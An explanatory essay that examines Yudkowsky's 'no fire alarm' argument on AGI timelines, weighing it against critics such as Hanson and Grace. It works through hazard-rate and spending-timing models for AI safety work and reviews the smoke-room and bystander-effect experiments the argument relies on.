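# The no-fire-alarm argument: acting on AGI risk without knowing the date

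## What the 2017 essay argues

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the whole range of human intellectual work. Definitions differ, so forecasters have to state which one they use. People who study AI disagree widely about when AGI will arrive. They call an estimate of the date a timeline, and the most useful timelines give probabilities, such as 10% by one year and 50% by a later one.

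The no-fire-alarm argument is about how to act on AGI risk when nobody knows when AGI will arrive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, published it in October 2017 in an essay titled "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence". He argues that no event will make it clear to everyone at once that AGI is close and that it is time to act, so people who wait for such an event will act too late or never. The extract in MIRI's newsletter that month ends by giving readers a choice between acting despite the uncertainty and not acting.

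### The proposal to wait

Yudkowsky was answering the view, held by several prominent AI researchers in the mid-2010s, that AGI was too far off for anyone to do useful work on its safety yet. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the view its best-known form in an early 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. He said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He didn't know whether evil AI might come in hundreds or thousands of years, but it was "so far away that I don't know how to productively work on that". A year later, the journalist Stacey Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* that he had made the same comparison at a San Francisco conference.

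Ng's remark combines two claims, that AGI is far away and that work done so far in advance achieves nothing. Yudkowsky disputes both.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who had been debating Yudkowsky for over a decade, made a more careful case for waiting in a September 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He argued that people will know more about the problem later and can save money now to spend on it then. He also argued that useful safety work tends to start from a concrete design, which nobody has for AGI. He found it absurd to build up a research field long before anyone can use it, and asked his interviewers to imagine people in the year 1000 founding a field to study nuclear war. He allowed for exceptions but wanted an argument that AI is one of them, and he was still asking for one in *Why not wait on AI risk?* (2022).

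Yudkowsky answers the claim that there is nothing to do by pointing to three research agendas that AI safety researchers had already published. He argues that anyone who thinks those are worthless should spend two hours by the clock looking for something better before giving up. He also argues that people who sincerely plan to act later should have a schedule that lists the tasks and how long before AGI arrives each one should start. He says those without one are procrastinating.

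Yudkowsky's argument about distance borrows an example from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Russell used it in a 2014 article in The Independent, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, written with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. In that article, a superior alien civilisation sends word that it will arrive in a few decades, and humanity replies that it will leave the lights on. In Yudkowsky's version, the aliens will land in thirty years and telescopes can already see their ship. Time retells a later version from Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, in which the aliens give 30–50 years' notice and receive an out-of-office message.

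Hardly anyone would accept the ship being thirty years away as a reason to do nothing about it. But the example assumes much of what people dispute about AGI, since everyone can see the ship, its arrival is certain, and the date is known. It shows that thirty years' distance alone doesn't excuse inaction, but it doesn't show how much to do about an arrival that might come in ten years, in two hundred, or not at all.

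### Alarm, smoke and common knowledge

The essay's title draws on Yudkowsky's view that people leave a building when a fire alarm sounds because the alarm makes leaving socially acceptable. He cannot recall a time when he left a building because of an alarm and there was a fire, so an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. In his sense, a *fire alarm* is a sign that everyone accepts and knows others accept, so nobody looks foolish for acting on it. *Smoke* is real evidence that reasonable people can still explain away.

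Common knowledge separates the two. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which every student knows that the instructor will be late, but each believes that she alone knows it. Once one of them says it aloud, each knows that the others know, and that they know she knows. People in a smoky room can be in the same position as the students before anyone speaks. Yudkowsky cites experiments in which groups often sat still in smoke that a lone person would have reported. He blames pluralistic ignorance, in which each member of a group privately doubts that all is well but takes the others' calm as evidence that it is.

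Katja Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, restates Yudkowsky's thesis as the claim that no development in AI will make the danger so clear that it becomes common knowledge worldwide that alarm is acceptable rather than embarrassing. This is a prediction about public opinion at least as much as about technology. Grace doubts that literal fire alarms work the way he describes. She suspects they work largely because they wake people up, people obey authority, and the noise is unbearable. She is agnostic about whether AGI will have an alarm in his sense.

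### The premises

Yudkowsky's numbered list mixes premises with illustrations and leaves out some of the most important steps. Put in order, the argument has six premises.

1. Hesitation about AGI is social. People who feel too uncertain to act mostly fear looking foolish, and they mistake that fear for doubt about the probability.
2. Big inventions look distant until shortly before they arrive, sometimes even to the inventors. His cases are powered flight and nuclear fission.
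3. The date depends on the best-informed people in the field, not on the average. If an ordinary researcher cannot see how to build AGI, that is weak evidence about what the leading project can do.
4. Present difficulty says little about future tools. Work that exhausts today's experts may be routine for students in a few years.
5. Confident long forecasts rest on no model of progress. The people who make them have not worked out what their view rules out in the near term.
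6. Every sign short of AGI itself will be arguable.

Yudkowsky offers a test of the social premise that readers can run on themselves. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance of AGI within some number of years, and you feel too unsure to support a certain policy. Now imagine that everyone on Earth gives the same 50% and agrees that the policy is the right response. If your reluctance vanishes, he argues, uncertainty about the date didn't cause it, since the probability has not changed. The test is clever, but your reluctance could also vanish for reasons unrelated to embarrassment. Many policies work better when everyone joins in, and other people's agreement is some evidence that the policy is sound.

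Yudkowsky supports the claim about tools with a rough estimate. He asked on Twitter how many years it takes before one computer science graduate can do in a week anything that the whole research community could once do with neural networks. The most common answer was five, though he admits that he did not know the respondents' credentials. Even if the figure is right, it measures how quickly hard things become easy after somebody has done them once. Nobody had built AGI, and going from impossible to barely possible could take much longer.

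Yudkowsky's evidence that the forecasters have no model is mostly an anecdote. At a conference where a panel of well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them for the least impressive achievement that they were very confident AI could not manage within two years. After a silence, two panellists tentatively answered. One named a robot that empties a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. Yudkowsky reasons that somebody who knows what will be impossible in ten years should have easier two-year predictions ready. He also points to a survey in which researchers' answers moved by decades with the wording of the question. This evidence comes from one side of the dispute, but the challenge is fair, and it applies just as well to people who are confident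 that AGI is close. Yudkowsky accepts this, and doubts that much of the talk in either direction is based on models of progress.

The argument depends most on the remaining premise, the one about signs, which Yudkowsky supports by describing a selection effect. People are poor judges of how much intelligence a task requires, and the impressive tasks that machines master first will tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. When the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, observers learned something about AI, but also learned that narrow methods are enough to play chess well. After any milestone, people can likewise conclude that the task was easier than it had seemed. Yudkowsky took AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat leading players at the board game Go, as a sign that existing techniques were more general than he had thought, but he couldn't prove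 this to someone who concluded that Go was easy. He remarks that one would need statistics from a thousand Earths to know that a Go victory comes ten years before AGI.

Yudkowsky thinks the signs that sceptics would accept will arrive too late to help. Some scientists will believe in AGI when they personally see how to build it, others when their own work stops feeling hard, and others when a machine impresses them in conversation as a person would. He thinks AGI may already exist by then.

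### What Yudkowsky leaves open

Yudkowsky argues that there will be no undisputed, socially accepted sign ten, five or two years before AGI. He is confident of this, though he thinks nobody can be that confident about the date itself. He writes that he does not know AGI to be imminent, that important breakthroughs may still be missing, and that after each one people will still not know how many remain. He does not deny that there will be evidence of its approach, and he sketches a future in which many striking papers appear and even sober researchers begin to talk of AGI in fifteen years, then ten. He also gives substantial probability to a secret project that outsiders learn of only when it succeeds.

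A person can consistently be unsure when something will happen and quite sure that people will disagree about it. But Yudkowsky goes further and expects knowledge about AGI to stay roughly as unclear as it was in 2017 until just before it arrives. Grace finds this part confusing. She expects the evidence, and the way people discuss it, to keep developing until AGI arrives.

### Three conclusions

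Readers have drawn at least three practical conclusions from the essay, and the premises do not support them equally.

| Conclusion | Premises it uses | What it needs besides |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Do not make action depend on an unspecified future sign | Hesitation is social; inventions look distant until late; signs will be arguable | No date and no probability |
| (b) Start some work now | The four premises about forecasting: late recognition, the best-informed few, future tools, missing models | Work that would help if done today, and a cost to putting it off |
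| (c) Treat AGI as more urgent than other causes | The same as for starting work | A probability of AGI by given years, the size of the harm, the good that extra work would do, and comparable estimates for the other causes |

The strongest of these arguments is the one against waiting for a sign. Someone who waits has to recognise the sign and then act on it. If the sign is arguable and other people's opinions are holding the person back, stronger evidence will bring more argument and leave them still feeling too unsure to act. Yudkowsky recalls that during MIRI's early fundraising, people who planned to donate "next year" were quite often planning the same thing a year later. He expects no better of institutions, arguing that authorities that disregard a thirty-year warning will not become competent when they get an uncertain five-year one.

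This conclusion rules out only waiting for an unspecified sign. Someone who names a sign in advance, along with the action it will trigger, has done what Yudkowsky asks of people who mean to act later. He doubts that anyone will write such a plan convincingly, but that is a separate objection, and each plan has to be judged on its details. Grace thinks few people are waiting for an alarm at all, in which case Yudkowsky has refuted a policy that hardly anyone follows. In her account, concern grows gradually as evidence accumulates and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking early, and each person chooses when in that process to act.

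An unpredictable date is not enough to justify starting work now. Ng admitted that he did not know when dangerous AI might come and still saw nothing productive to do, so reminding him that nobody knows would not have changed his mind. Yudkowsky's answer to him depends on the research agendas being useful, and the six premises have no bearing on that. Yudkowsky asks only that people who intend to work on AGI safety "later" spend a couple of hours every six months devising the best scheme they can, do some useful work on it, and publish the result, on Facebook if need be. Grace does not think the missing alarm alone justifies even that. She writes that somebody whose best guess was to do nothing should not "jump into action" on learning that no alarm will sound, but should read the available evidence and correct for the general bias towards looking calm.

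The essay's six premises do not establish that AGI should rank above other causes. Yudkowsky writes of a 50% chance "in N years" but never gives N a value. All six premises could be true whether the chance of AGI within twenty years is 2% or 60%, and a donor choosing between AGI safety and pandemic prevention might reasonably choose differently in those two cases. The premises about forecasting also make that chance harder to estimate, since they count against confident short timelines as well as long ones. Yudkowsky does not state this ranking as a conclusion, but readers can easily infer it from his tone, since he calls it reckless to put off all action and mocks laboratory heads who would rather discuss biased loan software.

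In an interview with AI Impacts, Hanson considered a scenario in which AI progress comes all at once, at a moment nobody can foresee, after an average wait of two centuries. The chance would then be 1 in 200 every year, which he called "pretty high", high enough that people had better do something. He rejected this scenario, arguing that innovation mostly comes in many small steps and that experienced researchers can tell they are not almost there. On his view, the chance for the next five years is far below what a constant 1 in 200 a year would imply.

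## When an unknown date is a reason to start now

Hanson's two-century scenario depends on a counterintuitive fact about chance, which one reader explained in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay with a twenty-sided die. If you roll the die until a 1 comes up, you will need twenty rolls on average. If you have already rolled eighty times without a 1, you should still expect to need twenty more, because past rolls don't affect future ones. You should also expect twenty more just before the roll that produces the 1, so your estimate will be off by nineteen rolls even though you reasoned correctly.

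If AGI's arrival is like rolling a 1 on a die thrown once a year, a well-informed forecaster may say "about twenty years" every year until it arrives. People who plan to act when the forecast gets shorter would then never act. So the date could stay obscure until the end even if nobody were embarrassed or biased. But the comparison doesn't establish how likely AGI is in any given year.

### Hazard rates and lead times

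Statisticians call the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet, its *hazard rate*. The die's hazard rate is 1 in 20 per roll. For an event that can happen at any moment, with a constant hazard rate of h per year, the chance that it happens within L years is

1 − e^(−hL)

where e is about 2.718. The term e^(−hL) is the chance of getting through all L years without the event, and the average wait is 1/h years.

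For AGI, L should be the *lead time* of the protective work, which is the time from starting the work until it is useful. Suppose the lead time is ten years. The chance that AGI arrives before the work is ready is about 39% if h is 0.05, 18% if h is 0.02, and 2% if h is 0.002. People with any of these estimates can truthfully say that nobody knows when AGI will come and that it might be next year, but those with the first estimate have a strong reason to hurry and those with the third have hardly any. Judging how urgent the work is therefore requires an estimate of the probability that AGI arrives before the work is ready, but not a date.

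Hanson accepts a version of this test. He told AI Impacts that anyone who wants to build up a research field early must argue that the time it takes to build roughly matches the time until people need it. But he thinks AI advances in small steps, so the wait might be only 10% longer or shorter than the average. If the average were two centuries, the earliest arrival would be about 180 years away, and the chance of arrival in the next decade would be practically nil. With a constant hazard rate and the same average, that chance would be about 5%.

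His evidence for small steps comes from the history of innovation. He says that in every field, the most cited papers collect only a small share of all citations. In a record of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800, the biggest jumps make up a small part of the total improvement. He grants that AlphaGo was a jump, but says it was no larger than others in seventy years of computing.

This is a good reason not to apply the die to AGI without further argument. But Hanson also needs to know how far there is left to go, and nobody can infer that from a smooth record of progress. He relies instead on the judgement of experienced researchers, which Yudkowsky trusts much less. A reader who sides with Hanson would use a hazard rate that is low now and rises later, while one who sides with Yudkowsky would find it hard to rule out a substantial rate today.

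### Starting now or waiting for a sign

Suppose the protective work takes ten years (L = 10), each year of it is worth the same, and h is 0.05. A group that starts today finishes all the work if AGI takes longer than ten years to arrive, and otherwise finishes only the part it does before then. On average it completes (1 − e^(−hL)) / (hL) of the work, or about 79%.

Another group waits for a sign. If the sign comes three years before AGI and the group has a 70% chance of heeding it, the group completes three of the ten years' work in 70% of cases and none in the rest. On average, it completes 21% of the work. This figure is slightly too high, since AGI might arrive in less than three years, too soon for a three-year warning.

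The calculation is highly simplified. It assumes that a year of work is worth the same whenever it is done, that half-finished work is half as good as finished work, and that the hazard rate is constant. It also ignores money and false alarms. Changing these assumptions doesn't always favor waiting. For example, if unfinished work is worthless, the group that starts today succeeds 61% of the time, while the group that waits never succeeds.

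A book, for example, is worthless until it is finished. In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord considered whether he still had time to write one. He estimated that a book needs about five years to have a real effect, and that there was a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI arriving within that time. (By transformative AI he means, loosely, AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific progress.) So the book would keep 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. His estimate corresponds to a constant hazard rate of about 4.5% a year, close to the 5% used above.

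Ord thinks governments, academics and civil society should do more to hedge against AGI arriving early. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk hedge too much against it and underrate projects that take five years or more.

Under these assumptions, waiting can't beat starting now, even with a better sign, because the group that starts today always has at least as many working years as the group that starts later. Waiting can win only if later work is worth more or money buys more later. If early work is so badly aimed that only a quarter of it is useful, starting now yields about 20%, just below the 21% from waiting. If a bigger team could do ten years' work in the last three, waiting would yield up to 70%, and it would win once early work lost a little over a tenth of its value.

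Oddly, the gap between starting now and waiting for the sign is also wider when AGI is far more remote. At a hazard rate of 0.002, starting now completes 99% of the work and waiting completes 21%. The wider gap can't be a reason to hurry. Starting now does well here because there is nearly always time to finish, and for the same reason the group could schedule a later start.

| Hazard rate per year | Average wait | Chance of arrival within 10 years | Work completed if started today | Work completed if started in 10 years |
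|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 years | 39% | 79% | 48% |
| 0.02 | 50 years | 18% | 91% | 74% |
| 0.002 | 500 years | 2% | 99% | 97% |

A planned delay of ten years loses 31 percentage points at the highest of these hazard rates and 2 points at the lowest. Each year the group waits reduces the programme's expected value by a fraction of about h. Delay is therefore worthwhile when interest on savings, better knowledge or better tools improve later work by more than h a year. That is difficult when h is 5%, but almost any investment achieves it when h is 0.2%. If the improvement never slowed, following this rule would mean waiting for ever, so the rule applies only as long as the gains last.

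The case against waiting for an unspecified sign therefore holds under a wide range of assumptions, but the case for starting today is less robust because it depends on how the hazard rate compares with what people gain by waiting.

### What a trigger has to do

Waiting for a sign is easier to defend if somebody has named the sign in advance and attached an action to it. For such a *trigger* to be of use, four things have to go right:

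1. The sign has to occur before AGI does.
2. It has to occur early enough for the action to work.
3. The people concerned have to recognise it.
4. They have to act on it.

The plan fails if any step fails. If each of the four steps has a 90% chance of succeeding given that the earlier ones did, the plan works about 66% of the time. At 80% each, it works about 41% of the time. The 70% in the calculation above was therefore optimistic, and it covered only recognition and action.

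The conditions also conflict with each other. A blatant sign, such as a machine that does most office jobs, is easy to recognise and hard to ignore, but it probably comes late. A benchmark score might come years earlier, but people will argue about what it means. Writing down precisely what the sign is beforehand, and assigning someone to check for it, makes it easier to recognise. Setting aside money and authority in advance makes it easier to act. So does practice, which is probably part of why people leave a building when the fire alarm rings.

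How early work must start depends on how long it takes. An emergency plan that takes six months needs six months' warning, and a new research field may need ten years'. The slow work can therefore start today, and the fast work can be left until a trigger occurs. Anyone who proposes a trigger should say roughly how far ahead of AGI they expect it to occur, so that others can tell which work can wait for it.

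A trigger can also go off too early, and Hanson's general worry about early alarm applies here. He fears that if many people worry publicly about AI before the problem is acute, the public will learn to treat the concern as scaremongering and take it less seriously when it matters. The percentages above don't account for this possible harm.

### The case for delay

People do better work when they know more, and it is hard to see what will be useful against a distant problem. Cotton-Barratt (2015) calls this difficulty "nearsightedness" in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, which builds on an earlier article by Ord on the timing of work against existential risks. As Cotton-Barratt summarises it, Ord's considerations mostly favour setting the right course and growing the field in the near term, and leaving direct work on specific problems until later. If AI develops in an unexpected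 direction, a technical fix for one kind of system may lose all its value, while a training programme or a pool of savings keeps most of its value.

Hanson has reasons for waiting besides the lack of a concrete design and the returns on savings. In his 2022 essay, he expects AI to spread as other broad technologies have, with many competing suppliers, and he expects people to deal with most problems as they appear. He compares losing control of an AI that runs a firm to a coup by the firm's managers, which existing methods usually handle well enough, and he thinks liability insurance can cover much of the harm to bystanders. He objects to making sudden arrival the standard assumption of everybody who thinks about the long-term future, though he accepts small groups exploring unlikely scenarios on small budgets.

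Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open *option value*. It arises when a decision is hard to reverse and useful information is on its way. Suppose a funder can pay for safety work on only one of two AGI designs, and each is equally likely to be the one that gets built. If she spends today, she has a 50% chance of backing the right one. If she waits three years and the answer is clear by then, she will certainly back the right one, provided that AGI hasn't already arrived. At a hazard rate of 0.05, the chance that it hasn't is 86%. Leaving aside how long the work itself takes, she should wait, for up to about fourteen years if the answer takes that long.

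But the example works only because she knows when the answer will come. If the answer becomes clear only when somebody builds AGI, the option to wait is worth nothing. Ord thinks this is roughly the real situation. He expects the uncertainty about timing to last until events are upon us, when only the most knee-jerk responses will be left. But people might learn which designs matter well before they learn the date. Early work can also produce some of this information, because people who try to make present systems safe find out which methods fail. A funder who spends a little on both designs may learn more than one who only waits.

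Hanson's case is therefore strongest when applied to expensive, specialised work on systems that do not exist yet. It is much weaker for training people or for cheap exploratory research, because both can be useful whichever design succeeds.

### Models of when to spend

Cotton-Barratt argues that when a problem might need solving soon or much later, people working now should put more emphasis on the case where it comes soon. Only they can help in that case, whereas decades of other people's work will go into the later one. Extra work has diminishing returns, so a year of effort does more good where less effort will ever be available.

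He turns this into a formula for comparing work aimed at AGI within 20 years with work aimed at AGI 20 to 70 years away. He assumes that nobody knows how hard the safety problem is, even to within a factor of ten. In that situation, he argues, each doubling of the total effort adds about the same amount to the chance of success, so one extra unit of work is worth less in proportion to the total. The value of work for the early case, relative to the later one, is then a product of three ratios:

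- how likely early arrival is compared with later arrival
- how relevant today's work would be in each case
- how much total work the later case will receive compared with the early one

Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at the institute for their guesses. The median answers were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to about 3.3. Although his colleagues thought later arrival more than four times as likely, by these estimates work on the early case was about three times as valuable.

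Cotton-Barratt then made a second model in which work today attracts more work tomorrow, so the field grows exponentially. This favours the later case, because the field has more time to grow. With the same guesses about likelihood, work on the later case came out about 50% more valuable. He chose the two models to err in opposite directions and expects the truth to lie between them.

The inputs are very uncertain, with only five to eight widely varying guesses for each ratio. Multiplying all the lowest guesses in the first model gives about 0.1, and multiplying all the highest gives about 150. His modest conclusion still holds that neither kind of work beats the other by several orders of magnitude, so the low probability of early arrival is not automatically a reason to ignore it. He also assumed that AI safety is valuable, so his result can't persuade anyone who doubts that.

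*Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* raises another problem for his emphasis on the early case. A funder should count both how far extra work would reduce the chance of an AI takeover and how good the future would be without one. The essay argues that the future is likely to go better by default if AGI comes later, partly because AI would then probably improve more slowly and institutions would have longer to respond, so preventing a takeover would be more valuable in that case.

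Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, ask how fast funders should spend. They imagine one funder who controls all the money for AI risk and divides it each year between safety research, influence over AI developers, and savings. Research and influence build up into what they call preparedness. As preparedness grows, the chance that AGI goes well rises slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. They search for the spending schedule that gives the best chance of success, averaged over the years in which AGI might arrive.

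In most of their scenarios, the best schedule spends between 5% and 35% of the capital each year. They estimated that actual spending was at most 3% a year. If safety is hard, the best rate is 35% when the median date for AGI is 2030, but only around 5 or 6% when it is 2050.

They recommend this much spending even though they assume that savings grow by 20% a year at first and 8.5% later, which should favour waiting under the simple rule above. The main reason is diminishing returns. They assume that doubling a year's research budget speeds up research by only 23%, so a large sum saved for the last few years would buy little. On that figure, doing ten years' research in three would take about 55 times the annual budget. In their model, influence also loses half its value in just under three years and becomes more expensive as other groups compete for it.

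Their most relevant result for Yudkowsky's argument comes from a version with an alarm, from which the funder learns exactly how long remains until AGI. An alarm six months ahead, after which the funder can spend a tenth of its money, makes the outcome 36% better on their measure. An alarm a year ahead, after which it can spend a fifth, makes the outcome 56% better. A funder who can count on an alarm does best to spend more in the years before it, rather than save up for it. Cook and Corlouer had not expected this. They guess that the alarm works like having extra money from the beginning, which makes it worth heading straight for the steep part of the curve. If they are right, even a perfect alarm would not be a good reason to wait, at least when it comes only months ahead.

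Saving does win in some of their cases. It can win even with a median date of 2030 if success is unlikely now but a few decades of preparation would greatly improve the odds, other catastrophes are unlikely in the meantime, and influence over developers either stays affordable or doesn't matter much.

There are good reasons not to rely on the exact percentages. The model has about 40 inputs that users must set, and Cook and Corlouer consider its biggest weakness to be how poorly it models research by outsiders. Real funders also control only part of the money and react to each other. The best schedule generally does only 5 to 15% better than spending just the returns on the capital. Savings can also be lost. More than half of the $32.3 billion that Cook and Corlouer counted as the wider community's wealth in October 2022 belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX went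 bankrupt the following month.

### Two mistakes about not knowing

Some people treat uncertainty as if it were safety. The blogger Scott Alexander named this mistake in his 2023 post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He summarizes it as the argument that because nobody can predict anything about a situation, "it'll be fine". He says people reasoned this way about AI timelines for years, and replies that when you have no idea when something will happen, "sometimes the answer turns out to be 'soon'".

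Alexander was answering Tyler Cowen, an economist who writes the blog Marginal Revolution and who had argued that the course of AI is radically uncertain. In the discussion under *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, one participant reads Cowen more charitably, as saying that radical uncertainty counts against any *particular* risk. This has some force, because if many futures are possible, a detailed story about one of them deserves little confidence. But the claim that AGI will arrive within ten years covers every way it might arrive in that time, and small chances add up. Another participant remarks that real uncertainty should make optimists more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic.

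It is a mistake to act as if the hazard rate h were zero because it is unknown, since zero would be the most confident estimate of all. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as usual because experts also find it credible that the volcano will stay quiet. He made the point again in the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, recorded in July 2026, which includes treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual in its list of common mistakes.

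The opposite mistake is to treat the lack of an alarm as evidence of danger. No alarm has sounded for a hostile alien fleet either, and if that were reason enough to prepare, people would have to prepare for every catastrophe that might come without warning. Russell's alien example avoids this problem because the aliens in it have sent a message saying they are coming.

The absence of an alarm doesn't make it more likely that AGI is near. Suppose you think AGI has a 20% chance of arriving within ten years. If Yudkowsky is right that no alarm will sound whether AGI is near or not, the lack of an alarm isn't evidence either way, and your estimate should stay at 20%. If he is wrong, and an alarm would already have sounded in 30% of the cases in which AGI is that close, the lack of an alarm is mildly reassuring, and your estimate should fall to about 15%. His argument can change how people act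 on their estimate, by showing that a plan to wait for the alarm will fail, but the estimate itself has to come from somewhere else.

Grace's practical advice is similar. She compares AGI to the shape of the Earth when most people thought it was flat. People should not have concluded that it was round just because it might be and no event would ever settle the question publicly. They should have looked at the evidence as it came in and allowed for other people's reluctance to look odd. She recommends the same for AI, and also suggests looking for ways to reduce the bias towards nonchalance in the wider conversation, so that speaking early is easier.

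Correcting one's own estimate for that bias can matter even if the correction is modest. Someone who hears estimates of about a 1% chance of AGI a year, and concludes that embarrassment has halved them, would move to 2%. For a programme with a ten-year lead time, the chance that AGI arrives first would rise from about 10% to 18%. Grace doesn't say how large the correction should be, and its direction may depend on the company a person keeps, since calm may look foolish among people who already fear AI.

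## Experiments on people who see smoke

The best-known evidence for a bias towards looking calm comes from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley ran in New York in the 1960s. This experiment is the basis of Yudkowsky's account of why people hesitate.

### The smoke-filled room

For *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), Latané and Darley invited students to an interview about life at an urban university and gave them a questionnaire to fill in while they waited. Artificial smoke then began to drift in through a wall vent. The experimenters secretly watched whether anyone would report it, and ended the trial if nobody had done so within six minutes of noticing it. They compared three conditions.

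| Who was in the room | People tested | Who reported the smoke |
|---|---|---|
| One participant alone | 24 | 18 people (75%) |
| One participant and two actors who ignored the smoke | 10 | 1 person (10%) |
| Three ordinary participants | 24, in 8 groups | Somebody in 3 of the 8 groups (38%) |

The result with the actors is the most dramatic, but Grace finds it unsurprising, because it's normal to give some weight to two companions who seem untroubled. The groups of three ordinary participants are more revealing, because any calm they saw came from people in the same position as themselves.

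If each person in a group of three had been as likely to report the smoke as people who were alone, at least one would have reported it in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Someone did in only 38%. Three of the 24 people reported the smoke, and only one of them did so in the first four minutes. Eight groups is a small sample, and the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 76%, but even the top of that range is far below 98%. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that each person is less likely to report smoke when others are present. It is much weaker evidence that a group of three is less likely to report smoke than one person alone, since with so few groups the gap between 38% for groups and 75% for people alone could be chance.

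Afterwards, the people who had not reported the smoke said they had not thought it was a fire. Many took it for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two suggested it was a truth gas to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. People in groups also noticed the smoke later, which accounts for some of their delay in reporting it. Half of those alone noticed it within five seconds, while the first person in a group typically took 20. Latané and Darley thought people let their eyes wander when they are alone but keep them on their work among strangers.

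Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 that he had read of several replications and variations and didn't expect the result to be overturned, though he put a "maybe-not marker" on it, as he did on all psychology at the time. Grace's article includes film of a rerun led by the psychologist Dominic Abrams. He told her that it used real participants and, as he recalled, included groups without actors, and that people were always slower in company. But his team never wrote it up, so it is little stronger as evidence than an anecdote.

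### Later research on bystanders

Many more studies have tested whether people help others in an emergency. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from studies done between the 1960s and 2010, covering more than 7,700 participants. The average effect was g = −0.35, which means that people in company helped less than people alone by 0.35 standard deviations. If half of people would help when alone, an effect of that size means roughly 35% would help in company. The drop from 75% to 10% beside Latané and Darley's actors is several times larger than this average.

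The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies. Fischer and colleagues suggest that people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and more clearly, which agitates them more and makes them more willing to help. The effect was also weaker when the other bystanders were ordinary participants instead of passive actors, and when the bystanders knew each other.

In an earlier experiment, having company discouraged people from helping much less when the danger was greater. *The unresponsive bystander* (Fischer, Greitemeyer and colleagues, 2006) tested whether people would help a woman when a man became violent towards her. Some participants were alone and others sat with someone who posed as a second participant. The British Psychological Society reported that when the man was small and skinny, 50% of people helped if they were alone and 6% if they had company. When he was a large brute, the figures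 were 44% and 40%.

This result complicates both sides of the argument about AGI. It fits Yudkowsky's view that people fail to act while a threat looks doubtful, as he expects AGI to look until the end. But once the threat was plain, the presence of others hardly affected whether people responded, even though nobody had sounded an alarm. Obvious danger may therefore prompt people to act without an agreed signal, in which case his pessimism depends on the evidence staying arguable. The experiment can't show whether people responded to the seriousness of the danger or to its clarity, because the large man increased both. An AGI threat could be enormous and still be hard to see.

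Most bystander experiments measure whether a particular person acts, but a victim needs only somebody to act. The largest study of surveillance footage of bystanders covered 219 real public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander stepped in during about nine out of ten, and this was more likely when more people were present. Each person may be less likely to act in a larger crowd, but there are also more people who could step in.

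Some work on AGI risk resembles a street conflict in this respect. A few people can start a research programme even if many others do nothing, as MIRI did. But an international limit on AI development would need most of the leading companies and governments to take part.

### Embarrassment or information

Latané and Darley's research identified several processes that could stop bystanders from acting. EBSCO's reference article *Bystander intervention and social psychology* lists audience inhibition (fear of looking foolish), social influence (using others' behaviour to judge what is going on) and diffusion of responsibility (leaving the job to someone else).

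Yudkowsky explains the inaction mainly by people's fear of looking foolish. Latané and Darley put more weight on how people interpret the situation. They think a participant sees two calm faces and decides that the smoke is harmless, which fits what participants said afterwards. Grace doesn't think those statements settle the matter, because someone who wants to avoid seeming scared might well convince himself that the smoke is steam. She also notes that some of the people who stay put in the film don't look relaxed.

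Pluralistic ignorance can involve both processes, since people hide their worry to save face and then mistake each other's hidden worry for calm. Suppose the smoke alone makes you think there is a 50% chance of fire, and each of your companions, judging independently, would be three times as likely to sit still without a fire as with one. Two calm companions should then lower your estimate to 10%. But if they are sitting still only because you are, their calm isn't evidence, and it would be a mistake to lower your estimate from 50%.

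In another experiment, reported in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), Darley and Latané had participants overhear what sounded like an epileptic seizure. Some believed that only they could hear it, and others that one or four more people could. Everyone who believed they were the only listener helped, compared with 62% of those who thought four others were listening. Neither process explains this difference, because participants could not see the other listeners or be seen by them, so they had no calm faces to misread and little reason to worry about how they looked. Darley and Latané concluded that people felt less responsible when others might act.

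Yudkowsky's much earlier post *Bystander Apathy* gives diffusion of responsibility as one of two main causes of bystander inaction, but his 2017 essay attributes the smoke results to pluralistic ignorance alone. That is reasonable for the smoke room, where people who sat still were apparently risking their own lives. The omission matters more for AGI. Someone who assumes that specialists are handling the problem may keep assuming so after everyone agrees that AGI is close, because agreement about the danger doesn't settle whose job it is to respond.

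Grace suspects that something broader than fear is involved. Standing up to leave can feel like asking the group to follow, and it hurts when nobody does. She suggests imagining that you announce, as you leave, that you are just an unreasonably cautious person. The announcement should make leaving harder if people mainly dread looking frightened, and easier if they mainly dread seeming to give orders. Her intuition is that it would make leaving easier.

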